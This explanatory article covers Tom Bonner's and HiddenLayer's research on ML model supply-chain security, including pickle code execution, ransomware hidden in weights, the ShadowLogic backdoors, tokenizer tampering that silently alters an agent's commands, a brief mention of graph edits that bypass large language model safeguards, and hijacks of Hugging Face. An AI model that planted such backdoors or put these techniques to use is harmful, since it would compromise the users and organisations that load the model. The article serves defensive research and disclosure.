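# Tom Bonner on AI supply-chain security and the risks of model hubs

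## Who Tom Bonner is and what he argues

Tom Bonner is a security researcher who argues that people should treat a machine-learning model downloaded from a public site as they would any program from a stranger. He came to the subject from antivirus work. His staff-directory entry, The Org's *Tom Bonner*, lists posts in malware detection at Norman Shark, security consulting at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and threat research at Promon, Cylance and BlackBerry. In August 2022, HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells security products for AI, announced a new research team with Bonner as a senior director (HiddenLayer, 2022). By mid-2024 he was vice president of research, and HiddenLayer's company page still gave him that title in January 2026. His present position is uncertain because he is not among the ten researchers listed on HiddenLayer's *Advancing the Science of AI Security*,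 the research-team page the company had online in November 2026.

HiddenLayer's founders had also worked at Cylance, which used machine learning to recognise malware. They date the idea for the company to 2019, when attackers probed Cylance's model until they could build malicious files that it let through. Until then, most researchers studying attacks on machine learning had treated the subject as mathematics and looked for ways to make algorithms cope with malicious input. Bonner's team set out to study the software around the algorithm as well, including how people package, store and load models. One slide from *Malice in Chains*, a 2024 conference talk by Janus, Bonner and Wickens, is headed "ML models are just files", which is roughly how an antivirus analyst would see them.

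### Models, hubs and the supply chain

A stored model is a large collection of numbers and a description of how to combine them. To find the numbers, a training program repeatedly shows the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers slightly. In *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, Wickens, Janus and Bonner (2022) worked with ResNet18, an image classifier that someone else had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures in a thousand classes. ResNet18's numbers take up about 44 megabytes, which was small for a model even in 2022.

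A pretrained model is one that someone else has trained and others can download and reuse. People reuse models mostly because training a large one takes money, time, data and specialised hardware, while downloading one takes a few minutes. A team that wants to spot faults in photographs of machine parts can start with a general image classifier and train it a little further on its own pictures, which is called fine-tuning. However, the team can't see how the original model was trained. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Threats* (2023) notes that a publisher can share a model without sharing its training data. Nobody can work out what a model will do by reading eleven million numbers.

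Much of this sharing happens on model hubs, public sites where people upload and download models. Bonner and his colleagues often call them "model zoos". Hugging Face is the best known. Its users, from individual researchers to companies such as Google and Microsoft, had uploaded more than 500,000 models by early 2024, according to HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*.

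Before anyone can upload a model, its maker has to save it from a running program's memory to a file. Engineers call this serialization, and they call loading the file back deserialization. PyTorch, one of the main software libraries for building models, has long relied on pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved object as well as data, so it can run code as soon as someone loads it. Hugging Face designed a newer format, Safetensors, to replace formats like pickle. It stores a model's numbers and no executable code.

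A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component they obtained from someone else. According to a HiddenLayer post, such attacks work because customers examine a familiar supplier's product less closely, and because one compromised supplier has many customers. In the same post, HiddenLayer estimates that intruders who tampered with SolarWinds' network-management software affected close to a hundred of its customers. An attack through the software company Kaseya reportedly affected over a thousand organisations. Machine-learning developers who installed test builds of PyTorch for Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 also received a malicious package that copied secrets from their machines. That package was ordinary software, but Bonner is concerned that a model can carry an attack in the same way.

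### The argument

Bonner has not published the argument in numbered form, but it comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model behaves like code, and someone can tamper with it to make it do harm.
2. People load downloaded models without checking them.
3. Models lack the signing, integrity checks and malware scanning that are common for other software.
4. So people should handle a downloaded model as untrusted software.

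This account of Bonner's views draws mostly on two sources. The first is a podcast interview with Bonner and his colleague Eoin Wickens, The CyberWire's *Can ransomware turn machines against us?* (February 2023). It is the better guide to Bonner's own views because the transcript shows who said what. The second is "Malice in Chains", a talk that Bonner, Wickens and Marta Janus, another HiddenLayer researcher, prepared for the security conference CanSecWest in 2024. Bonner and Janus were the listed speakers that June at a Lisbon conference of OWASP, a software security foundation. The wording of the slides and abstract therefore can't be attributed to Bonner alone.

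Bonner's claim that models behave like code is the boldest of his premises and the one that most needs qualifying. In the interview, he based it on pickle files. Python's documentation, he pointed out, had for about ten years carried a red warning against opening pickle files from untrusted sources, because they can contain executable code. He said people had known of the problem for some time, and his team wanted to take it "to its logical extreme" by hiding ransomware inside ResNet18 that would run when the model loaded. By the time of the Lisbon talk, the claim had become more general. The abstract in OWASP's *Malice in Chains* (2024) describes models as "essentially code".

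The premise that models are "essentially code" is true of only some model formats, and Safetensors is the plainest exception. In 2022, Wickens and colleagues reviewed sixteen formats and marked nine as able to run code on loading and seven as not. They corrected that list in their slides two years later. They had marked ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, as able to run code, but in 2024 they reported no code execution so far, only a flaw that lets a file reach outside its own folder. They had marked SavedModel, the format of Google's TensorFlow library, as safe, but then showed that a model in that format can read and write files on the victim's machine, and so plant a program that runs later. The premise still applied to much of what people downloaded, because pickle was the most common format on Hugging Face as of 2023.

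Bonner based his claim about people's habits on experience. "I think data scientists are quite used to just downloading a model," he told The CyberWire, and then loading it on their own machine or a cloud server without any security check. He added that most security software did not look closely at models either, so careless users had no other protection. He was well placed to form this impression, but he offered no survey or count to support it. His argument can hold even if he is somewhat wrong about these habits, since an attacker needs only one employee at a company to load the wrong file.

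When someone installs an ordinary program, the operating system can often check a cryptographic signature, which shows who published the program and whether anyone has changed it since, and antivirus software can scan the file. Bonner said that very little of this existed for models, so a reputable vendor could pass a subverted model on to its clients and "nobody would really be able to know or tell". The CanSecWest slides go further, describing models as having no digital signatures, integrity checks or malware scanning.

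That claim goes too far on scanning. Wickens and colleagues had themselves reported in 2022 that Hugging Face was scanning uploaded models for malicious pickle files, and that the security firm Trail of Bits had released a free tool to do the same. The Lisbon abstract makes the narrower claim that these checks are not routine. This premise is also the most likely to go out of date, since it describes what the industry had not yet built. In November 2025, *Inside HiddenLayer's Research Team* (Pearcy, 2025) reported that the company's researchers were taking part in a working group on a shared standard for model signing.

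Bonner draws two conclusions, one stricter than the other. In Lisbon, he and Janus argued that attackers can exploit models like any other software, so models "should be treated as such". In the interview, he began by telling listeners not to load untrusted models, then corrected himself mid-sentence and advised against loading any model from the internet on a corporate machine or in an expensive cloud environment. Few companies could treat all their downloaded software that way. The stricter advice makes sense only if models lack the safeguards that other software has. A valid signature and a clean scan give users some reason to trust a program, but in early 2023 they could seldom get either for a model. Where they can, Bonner's argument supports ordinary caution rather than a ban.

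Bonner also judged that the attack needed little skill and was within reach of "script kiddies", novices who run other people's tools. Asked whether anyone was actually using it, he said that his team was "just starting to uncover" such attacks, and named three hacking toolkits, Cobalt Strike, Metasploit and Mythic, that people had begun to use with pickle files. This is evidence that attackers had the means, but he named no victim.

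### What Bonner wrote and what the company published

HiddenLayer has published a lot on this subject, and only some of it is Bonner's work. He co-wrote the December 2022 ransomware demonstration with Wickens and Janus. The best summary of the argument, that companies should treat pretrained models "just like any untrusted software", comes from Janus, in an interview for Dark Reading's *Machine Learning Models*.

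In February 2024 HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could take over a Hugging Face service that converts models to Safetensors. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024) names Wickens and Kasimir Schulz as the researchers. Bonner presented the finding as part of "Malice in Chains" but is not named as one of its discoverers. The 2023 post on supply-chain threats has no named author, so it is credited here to HiddenLayer.

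In October 2024 Bonner was again a co-author, of *ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024), which changed the argument by describing a backdoor that needs no malicious program. Some formats store a model's computational graph, which specifies the operations the model applies to its input and their order. The researchers added a few operations to the graph of a ResNet classifier so that it would label any picture containing pure red pixels "tench", a kind of fish. On eleven test pictures, the altered model gave the same labels as the original. When the researchers put a red square in the corner of each picture, the model labelled all eleven "tench".

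In 2023 Bonner worried that opening a file could run a stranger's program. ShadowLogic adds the risk that a stranger can build instructions into the model's own calculations, even if loading the file does nothing harmful. This strengthens the case for distrust, because one of the obvious remedies, scanning only for code that runs on loading, would not detect such a backdoor. Bonner, quoted in HiddenLayer's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024), called backdoors of this kind "a critical concern".

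That is his most recent known statement on the subject. The public record of Bonner's views is mostly from 2022 to 2024, and there is no known statement from 2025 or 2026 in which he revises, defends or updates them. His colleagues continued the work under their own names. In *ShadowLogic*, a conference paper on the same technique, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) changed the graph to bypass the safeguards of large language models. Ring and Divyanshu (2025) returned to the technique that August in *Persistent Backdoors*. HiddenLayer credited only its research team for *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), its report on malware it had found in a popular repository that imitated an OpenAI release.

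HiddenLayer has meanwhile shifted its emphasis towards agents, AI systems that browse the web, run code and act on a user's behalf. Janus, speaking for HiddenLayer on its 2026 threat report, said that agents fundamentally change the threat model. In September 2026 the company raised $100 million. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reported that it would spend the money on protecting agents, especially coding agents, while they run.

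## How a downloaded model can run code

The attack Bonner described to The CyberWire depends on the instructions inside a pickle file. When someone loads the file, Python runs these instructions in order on a small virtual machine, a simulated computer that supports about 70 kinds of instruction. Most of them put a value on a stack, a pile where the last item added is the first to come off, or combine values already there. To rebuild a list of three numbers, for example, the machine makes an empty list, puts the numbers on the stack and moves them into the list. When it reaches the stop instruction, it returns the top item on the stack as the loaded object.

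This machine cannot repeat a step, choose between two steps or add. It can still do harm because it can hand work over to Python, though the security firm Trail of Bits noted in *Never a dill moment* (2021) that its limits could reasonably suggest otherwise. Pickle needs to do this because programmers often save objects of types they have defined themselves, and to rebuild one, it has to find the definition and call it. The CanSecWest slides list four instructions that make this possible. Three can import something from any Python module, and the fourth calls it with whatever arguments the file supplies.

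Pickle does not restrict these instructions to harmless functions. A file can import a function that runs commands on the computer, call it with the attacker's command, and then rebuild the model as usual. The user gets a working model and has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

These risks were already publicly known. The warning Bonner cited from the documentation for Python's *pickle* module includes the sentence "Only unpickle data you trust." Trail of Bits altered a model so that loading it sent the files in the current folder to a remote server. The firm took its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021. They replied two days later that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from and whether to trust it. Bonner told The CyberWire, "We're by no means the first," since others had already released tools for attacking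 pickle files and for hiding data in models.

### Ransomware inside an image classifier

In December 2022 Bonner's team combined those two techniques. Researchers usually prove they can run code by opening a harmless program such as a calculator. Wickens and colleagues used Quantum, a real strain of ransomware, because they thought its destructiveness would make more of an impression on security staff. To get it past antivirus software, they scattered it through ResNet18's weights, the numbers that set how much each input counts, instead of leaving it in the file as one recognisable block. Hiding a message inside other data like this is called steganography.

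ResNet18 stores each weight in 32 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give the rough size and 23 give the precise value. The last few of those 23 matter least, much like the final digits of a long decimal, and the researchers overwrote them with pieces of the hidden program. Each of the model's largest layers has 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 = 2,359,296 weights. If an attacker changes eight bits in each weight of one such layer, the space available is:

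2,359,296 × 8 = 18,874,368 bits

18,874,368 ÷ 8 = 2,359,296 bytes, or about 2.4 MB

That is a quarter of the layer's 9.4 MB. Changing only three bits per weight still leaves room for about 885 KB, enough for many malicious programs.

The model keeps working because the changes are small. Overwriting the last eight of the 23 bits alters a weight by at most 255 parts in 8,388,608, or about 0.003%. In the researchers' example, a weight of −0.0078125 became roughly −0.0078127. Overwriting all 23 bits could have almost doubled it. Each artificial neuron multiplies many inputs by their weights and adds up the results, so tiny errors in both directions partly cancel out. The classifier changes its answer only if the remaining error is large enough to put a different label ahead. According to the CanSecWest slides, changing up to eight bits makes no visible difference to accuracy, though the slides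 give no measurements.

A program hidden this way cannot start itself, so the researchers added a short piece of code to the model's pickle file. As PyTorch rebuilt each layer, this code looked for the hidden program, reassembled it, checked that it was complete and ran it in memory. On the test machine, the ransomware ran as soon as PyTorch loaded the model.

The demonstration hid ransomware in a model's weights and used pickle to run it. The pickle step matters more, because the same bits hidden in a Safetensors file would be harmless unless another program extracted them. The researchers concluded that defenders should look for code that runs when a model loads, because an encrypted program is very hard to distinguish from the ordinary noise in the last bits of the weights.

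### "TensorFlow models are programs"

PyTorch and a few other libraries use pickle. In May 2023, HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Models are Code*, which has no named author, extended the argument beyond them to Keras and TensorFlow, two libraries associated with Google.

Keras lets a model's author insert a custom Python function, called a Lambda layer, between the ordinary layers. With its older file format, Keras saves that function as compiled code and runs it when someone loads the model. HiddenLayer had already found a file that used this, which someone had uploaded on Christmas Day 2022 to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files. The code only printed the word "INFECTED", and HiddenLayer thought it was probably the work of a researcher testing antivirus products.

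TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a computational graph, and HiddenLayer found no way to put arbitrary Python code directly into one. But a graph can include operations that read files, write files and list the contents of a folder. HiddenLayer built one model that returned the contents of a text file on the user's machine and another that wrote a new file whenever someone ran it. An attacker could use the second method to replace a program or a web page already on the machine.

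HiddenLayer did not need a bug for any of this. TensorFlow's developers had used the heading "TensorFlow models are programs" in their security notes and had warned that a running model might read and write files, use the network and start other processes. About six weeks before HiddenLayer's post, the security blogger 5stars217 wrote in *On malicious models* (2023) that the behaviour was "by design" and not a vulnerability. In *My model is malware to you* (2025), academic researchers systematically examined TensorFlow's functions and presented an attack built on the same kind of hidden capability.

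HiddenLayer attributed the risk in pickle to poor development choices but considered TensorFlow unsafe by design. The distinction is useful, but pickle also does what its designers intended, and the poor choice was to use it for files that strangers exchange. *The New Frontier of Security* (2025), from Google's open-source staff, describes both pickle and TensorFlow's SavedModel as formats "designed to include arbitrary code".

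HiddenLayer reported its TensorFlow findings to Google before publishing them. Google replied that the issue was "not severe enough for us to track it as a security bug", recommended that people run untrusted models in a sandbox, and invited HiddenLayer to post the issue publicly. HiddenLayer answered that not everyone would routinely use a sandbox, although they "almost certainly should". It added that a malicious model could still do damage inside one, for example by stealing or corrupting the training data kept there.

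Google was right not to call this a vulnerability. A vulnerability is normally a way to make software do something its developers meant to prevent, and TensorFlow's developers had never promised to contain a hostile model. They could not have fixed the problem with a small patch, because legitimate models use the same operations. They now tell users, more bluntly than in the policy HiddenLayer quoted, that running an untrusted model "is equivalent to running untrusted code", and they do not treat problems that arise only from doing so as vulnerabilities.

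HiddenLayer had the stronger argument about what happens in practice. A warning in a security file helps only the people who read it, and anyone who loads a model without checking it is unlikely to build an isolated environment first. Google could have kept its definition of a bug and still made the default safer, perhaps by asking users before a downloaded model accessed their files. Both companies accepted Bonner's first premise, that a TensorFlow model is a program, but they disagreed about who was responsible for acting on it.

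### Safer loading and its failures

In 2021, PyTorch's maintainers gave much the same answer as Google. They went further in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, by replacing unrestricted pickle with a restricted loader as the default for loading files (PyTorch, 2025). The new loader does not import new functions and calls only those on an approved list, which is enough to rebuild a set of weights. In *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on the developers' forum, mikaylagawarecki explained the change and pointed to a case in which an intern at ByteDance reportedly attacked the company's training systems, partly by putting malicious code in saved models. Files that store a whole model object now load only if the user approves the extra components or turns the restriction off.

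The restricted loader also had a serious flaw. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, credits Ji'an Zhou with finding that a malicious file could still run code in the supposedly safe mode. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected every version up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6, which made the restricted loader standard, fixed it. Users of older versions had to choose the safe mode themselves, so some of those still exposed when the flaw became public in April 2025 had been careful.

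A second flaw affected users who had kept the new default. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory during restricted loading and potentially run code, in all versions up to 2.9.1. PyTorch's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.10. The new default was still an improvement, because attackers now needed an unpatched bug or a user who had turned the protection off, instead of a documented pickle feature that would work on almost anyone.

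Sometimes another programmer turns off PyTorch's restricted loading on the user's behalf. HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026) describes a fault in Flair, a library for analysing text, whose code sets PyTorch to unrestricted loading whatever the default is. Esteban Tonglet, the HiddenLayer researcher who found it, emailed the developers in December 2025 and again in February. HiddenLayer had received no reply when it published the report on 26 February 2026, and the latest version of Flair still had the problem. GCVE's *CVE-2026-31253* (2026) records a similar fault in the flash-attention training framework, which loads saved models without explicitly enabling the restriction.

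Keras shows how hard it is to make a flexible format safe. Its newer files describe a model's layers in JSON, a plain-text format for data, and a "safe mode", on by default, is supposed to refuse Lambda layers that contain code. Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found three ways around it:

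- They wrote a file that named an ordinary Python function as if it were a layer, and Keras called the function. Keras's developers responded by accepting names only from a short list of trusted modules, most of them part of Keras.
- They then used one of Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off while the model was loading.
- They found that when someone loaded a file in the older format with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting and gave no warning.

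The team found three more flaws in Skops, a Hugging Face library that also stores models as JSON and is advertised as a secure way to load them. All six flaws let a model run code when someone loaded it. JSON contains no code, but both libraries turned the text back into Python objects without checking carefully enough which functions the text could make them call. Formats that limit what a model can express, such as ONNX with its restricted set of operations, give an attacker fewer options but also suit fewer models.

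HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025), by Tonglet and Schulz, describes another hole in safe mode, this one in a feature that lets a Keras model include a component built in PyTorch. Keras stored that component as a pickle, encoded as text inside the JSON, and had PyTorch load it with the restriction off. The advisory rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. It affected only versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, and Keras's developers published a fix two weeks after Tonglet and Schulz reported it.

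When Digregorio and colleagues reported the problem with the older format, Google's security team declined to fix it and said it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. The team wrote in one reply that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code" and that "models are code". HiddenLayer had used almost the same words as a title two years earlier. The Keras developers fixed the problem anyway, evidently because they thought a setting with "safe" in its name should provide some protection.

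The Milan team's survey suggests they were right to worry about the name. They asked 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models to rate how comfortable they would be running various pieces of code. With safe mode off, respondents gave Keras an average of 4.5 out of 10, and 44 worried that the model might run code. With it on, the average rose to 7.8 and only eight worried. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts. The answers also don't quite fit Bonner's picture of data scientists who download models without a thought, since most of these people recognised the danger when a setting pointed to it. PyTorch's setting has a less obvious name, "weights only", and 28 of the 53 raised the same concern when the code showed it switched off.

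### Beyond the weights

Google recommends Safetensors for sharing only a model's weights, reasoning that a file with nothing else in it cannot run code. This advice is sound for the weights file, but a program also needs to know how the layers fit together and, for a language model, how to turn text into numbers and back. On Hugging Face, publishers usually put this information in separate files next to the weights, and the user's software reads those too.

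Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in January 2026 that they could run code through such information in three libraries, one from NVIDIA, one from Salesforce, and one from a team at Apple and a Swiss university. All three used Hydra, a tool that reads the names of program components from a configuration file and creates them. The libraries' developers expected the names of their own model parts, but Hydra would accept the name of any Python function and call it with arguments from the file, as pickle does.

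Two of the three libraries worked only with Safetensors. The attack on Salesforce's library was in a configuration file beside the weights. The Apple team's library could also read its configuration from a section for descriptive text inside the Safetensors file. The format worked as intended, storing text and no executable code, but the library treated that text as an instruction.

All three developers fixed their libraries after Unit 42 contacted them in April 2025, and by December Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used the flaws. It had also counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face. Almost fifty of them used Hydra in some way, which leaves a lot of code to check, though using Hydra does not by itself make a library vulnerable.

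An attacker can also do harm without running any code when the model loads. A language model works with numbers, and a separate component, the tokenizer, uses a list of numbered pieces of text to convert text into numbers and the model's output back into text. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, May 2026), a HiddenLayer post, shows what happens when someone changes a single entry in that list. The model predicts the same number as before, but the tokenizer translates it into different text. In Microsoft's Phi-4, Divyanshu changed one entry so that every web address the model wrote led through an attacker's server. Another change turned a request to list files into a command that deleted one. A third attached an extra command, invisible to the user, to every action the model asked other software to carry out.

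The tampering works with models in Safetensors, ONNX and GGUF, another common format for language models. It also survives fine-tuning, because further training changes the weights but does not change the tokenizer's list. A company could train a downloaded model on its own data and still deploy the attacker's substitution. Before HiddenLayer's post, NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* had described how an attacker who could edit the same file might make a model read "deny" as "allow", or corrupt its answers after it had computed them correctly.

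How much damage this does depends on what the model is connected to. If a person is reading a chatbot's replies, a swapped word may produce a strange sentence or a bad link. An agent that can run commands may run an altered command before anyone sees it. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026), a security consultant's commentary on Divyanshu's findings, therefore advises companies to limit which tools an agent can use and which passwords and keys it can reach. Bonner's 2023 warning was about the moment when someone loads a model, but a tampered tokenizer can load without incident and do its damage weeks later, when the agent carries out an ordinary request.

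## How trust in a hub can be abused

Few users could check a model and its files for all of these tricks, so most judge a download by its source. They may trust it because a well-known company published it, thousands of others have downloaded it, or the hub's own software produced it. HiddenLayer's February 2024 research on the Safetensors converter showed how an attacker could exploit trust in the hub's own software.

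### The conversion service

By the time Safetensors appeared, people had uploaded many models to Hugging Face as pickle files. To help them switch, the company set up a web page where anyone could enter the name of a repository, the folder on the hub that holds a model and its files. A program downloaded the PyTorch file, saved its numbers as Safetensors and sent the result to the owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner could accept or reject. The request came from an official Hugging Face account called SFconvertbot. People could request conversion of any public model, including those they did not own.

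The service had to open the unsafe files to read the numbers inside them. It used PyTorch's loader, but Hugging Face had not turned on the loader's existing restricted mode, so a malicious pickle file could run code on the service during the conversion.

Trail of Bits had described this attack almost a year earlier in its *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the Safetensors software. In the audit's scenario, someone uploads a malicious model and the conversion script runs the model's code on the hub. The auditors did not know whether Hugging Face was using the script there, so they left the severity undetermined. They advised the company to add a warning first and later to restrict the loader or withdraw the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation request, and Trail of Bits recorded the problem as resolved in April 2023.

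That warning helped only people who ran the script by hand. The hosted service used the same loading code, but nobody was there to read the message. The warning now advises people who distrust a file to use the hosted service instead, which protects their computers but moves the risk to Hugging Face's.

Wickens and Schulz, the HiddenLayer researchers, first tried the attack on a local copy of the converter. They added a harmless instruction to AlexNet, an older image classifier. The instruction ran, but the converter rejected the model because the old and new files differed too much in size. Their code ran before the size check, so they used it to disable the check. They then submitted an altered model to the live service, which ran their code and opened a pull request. They also made the service contact a web address they controlled, which showed that code running on the service could send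 data out.

The researchers stopped there on the live service. They could see from the converter's code that it kept the bot's access token where other code in the service could read it. This token let the bot act under its official name. They inferred that an attacker could steal it and send pull requests in the bot's name to any public repository. HiddenLayer said it did not take the token, but the inference is still strong because the researchers had already run code inside the service and sent a message out of it.

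The evidence for mass hijacking is weaker. To alter every model that passed through the service, an attacker's code would have to stay in place after the service processed the first malicious file. Wickens and Schulz tested this only on an imitation they had built on Spaces, the Hugging Face hosting service where the converter also ran. They replaced one of the imitation's functions, refreshed the page and found the replacement still there. The change could therefore outlast a single visit, but they did not report whether it would survive a restart.

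HiddenLayer said it had shown how an attacker could automatically hijack any model submitted for conversion. The Hacker News called a takeover of the service "hypothetically possible". That description fits the mass hijacking but understates what the researchers did on the live service. A lasting takeover could also have exposed private models, because users had to give the service their own tokens to convert a private repository.

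To replace a public model, an attacker with the bot's token would still have needed its owner to accept the pull request. HiddenLayer expected most owners to accept, because the request would look like a security improvement from Hugging Face. It cited a Google image model that had been downloaded 3,836,972 times in the previous month. The model's owners had accepted the bot's request but rejected another that changed only the description. The attacker's version could be a valid Safetensors file and still contain weights altered to make a face-recognition system let the wrong person through.

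The owner could detect such a change by running a program to compare the two files, since a faithful conversion leaves the numbers identical, but would have to think of doing so. Even if the owner has not accepted the converted file, the demonstration on the model's page runs it, according to the standard message in the converter's current code.

To support its warning, HiddenLayer reported that SFconvertbot had made 42,657 contributions to repositories on the hub. Among the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten from Microsoft, those that had accepted the bot's changes had a total of 16,342,855 downloads in the previous month. These figures indicate how far an attack could have spread. HiddenLayer asked whether someone might already have compromised the service, but it did not report finding any altered models.

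HiddenLayer's announcement, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024), is less careful than the research. It mentions 905 models in a sentence about Google and Microsoft relying on the bot, but 905 is the total number of models the two companies hosted on Hugging Face. The research says only that the companies had accepted the bot's changes to some of those models.

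HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing. Hugging Face does not appear to have made a public statement, but it fixed the loader. The service is still running, and its published code now opens PyTorch files in restricted mode, as Trail of Bits had recommended in 2023. A user's copy of the converter on Hugging Face already had this change in June 2024, so the company probably made it within about four months. Restricted mode had a flaw before PyTorch 2.6, so the fix's effectiveness depended on which version of PyTorch the service used.

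Around the same time, an intruder gained access to Spaces. Hugging Face suspected that "a subset of Spaces' secrets could have been accessed without authorization", as quoted in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024). The company revoked a number of tokens and advised users to replace theirs, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*. Nobody has publicly connected this intrusion with the converter, but it suggests that attackers were interested in the kind of secret Wickens and Schulz had left alone.

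### Abandoned account names

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by a two-part name, the publisher's account followed by the model. Unit 42 found that when a publisher deleted an account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model's name. Programs that still used the old name would then download the new model. Unlike the attack on the converter, this one doesn't require a faulty loader or an owner who accepts a change.

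Users may notice if the publisher deletes the account, because their downloads fail until someone else claims the name. They are less likely to notice if the publisher first moves its models to another account, perhaps after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working. If the publisher later deletes the old account and a stranger registers the name, the redirection stops and users get the stranger's model without an error or interruption.

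Unit 42 tried this on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running models. Customers could deploy models straight from Hugging Face, and Google put a green tick beside those it had verified would run. Some of the ticked models belonged to accounts that no longer existed. Unit 42 registered one of these accounts and uploaded a model with a backdoor under the old name. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the isolated environment running it. The tick correctly indicated that the original model would run, but not who now owned the name.

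The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave the researchers initial access to the user's cloud environment. They removed the backdoors after both tests. They also searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them popular, that fetched models under names anyone could claim. In many of these projects, the models had moved but the old names still redirected to them, so the developers had no reason to check the names.

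Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks every day for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. That protects Google's customers, but other programs can still request a model from Hugging Face by name alone, unless their developers have specified the exact version. Unit 42 described no case of a real attacker taking over an abandoned name.

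### How often attackers use hubs

When Bonner told The CyberWire in February 2023 that his team was beginning to uncover real attacks, the evidence was weak. HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023), published that month, describes three hijacked model files. Two opened a connection for controlling the computer remotely, but only to the same machine or to an address on a private network. HiddenLayer thought someone had probably made these two for an authorised security test, though it could not rule out a targeted attack.

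The third file had a program hidden in its weights, much like the team's own ransomware demonstration, but the program only displayed a message that the computer was compromised. Its author had named it "benign", and someone uploaded the model to VirusTotal about half an hour after its creation. HiddenLayer guessed that a researcher or an attacker was testing whether antivirus products would detect it. No product detected any of the three files. This supports Bonner's complaint that security software ignored models, but it is weak evidence about attacks through hubs, since HiddenLayer found the files on VirusTotal and named no hub where anyone had shared them.

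A year later, JFrog, which sells tools for managing and checking software components, was scanning new models on Hugging Face several times a day. In February 2024, its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with harmful code, after excluding false alarms. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, adds that 95 percent of them used PyTorch and around a fifth opened a connection for remote control.

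JFrog wrote that most "malicious" code on the hub came from researchers and people hunting for bugs to report, so most of these models were probably not the work of criminals. One model gave a remote computer control of the user's machine, and JFrog traced that computer's address to a South Korean research network. A very similar model came with a warning not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine full of fake secrets to the attacker's server, but nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day.

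JFrog told a journalist that ten of the models were "truly malicious", meaning that loading them compromised the user's security, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, an Ars Technica article reposted by TNN Support. The hub had at least half a million models, so a hundred harmful ones would be at most one in 5,000, and ten at most one in 50,000. The real share may have been higher, since JFrog could count only the harmful models its scanner recognised.

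Victims are even harder to count. Users had reported another model from the same group as dangerous, and JFrog took this as a sign that the model had harmed them, but they might equally have reported it after inspecting it. Hugging Face blocked that model after several reports, although it usually marked suspicious files as unsafe and left them available to download.

Researchers continued to find small numbers of malicious models. ReversingLabs, another security company, found two on Hugging Face that gave attackers remote access, as heise online's *Hugging Face* reported. When JFrog (2025) announced the hub would use its scanner, it said the scanner had found 25 malicious models that the hub's other scanners had missed. JFrog had a product to promote, and such counts depend on what each company considers malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, its guide to JFrog's tool, cautions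 that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

### The fake OpenAI release

The clearest case of a criminal attack on the hub's users came in May 2026. Someone created a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" and copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script, so the attack did not depend on a malicious model file. The script printed fake training results to look like a normal loading program while, in the background, it downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

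The theft worked only on Windows. On Linux and Mac, the script failed without showing an error. The script took its instructions from a public website, so the attackers could alter what it did without changing the repository again. Neither restricted loading nor a switch to Safetensors would have protected users, because the malware was in a separate script that they ran themselves. The incident supports Bonner's advice to distrust downloads from a hub, but not his claim that models are code.

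Before Hugging Face removed it, the repository was first on the hub's list of trending models, with approximately 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which discovered the malware, judged both figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and digits, and ten fit neither pattern.

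This is good evidence that most of the likes were fake. HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown of the downloads, so its judgement about them rests mainly on the fake likes and on how quickly the total grew. Even a genuine download could infect only someone who ran the script, so the number of victims is unknown and can't be inferred from the download count of 244,000. The count did help the attackers, because it would have made the repository look like a very popular OpenAI release to newcomers browsing the trending list.

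HiddenLayer found nearly identical scripts in six repositories that another account had uploaded two weeks earlier under names borrowed from well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The attackers also shared a server with a campaign that had planted malware in npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, so HiddenLayer thought the two might be linked. If so, these attackers had no special interest in machine learning and were using Hugging Face as another place where people download and run software.

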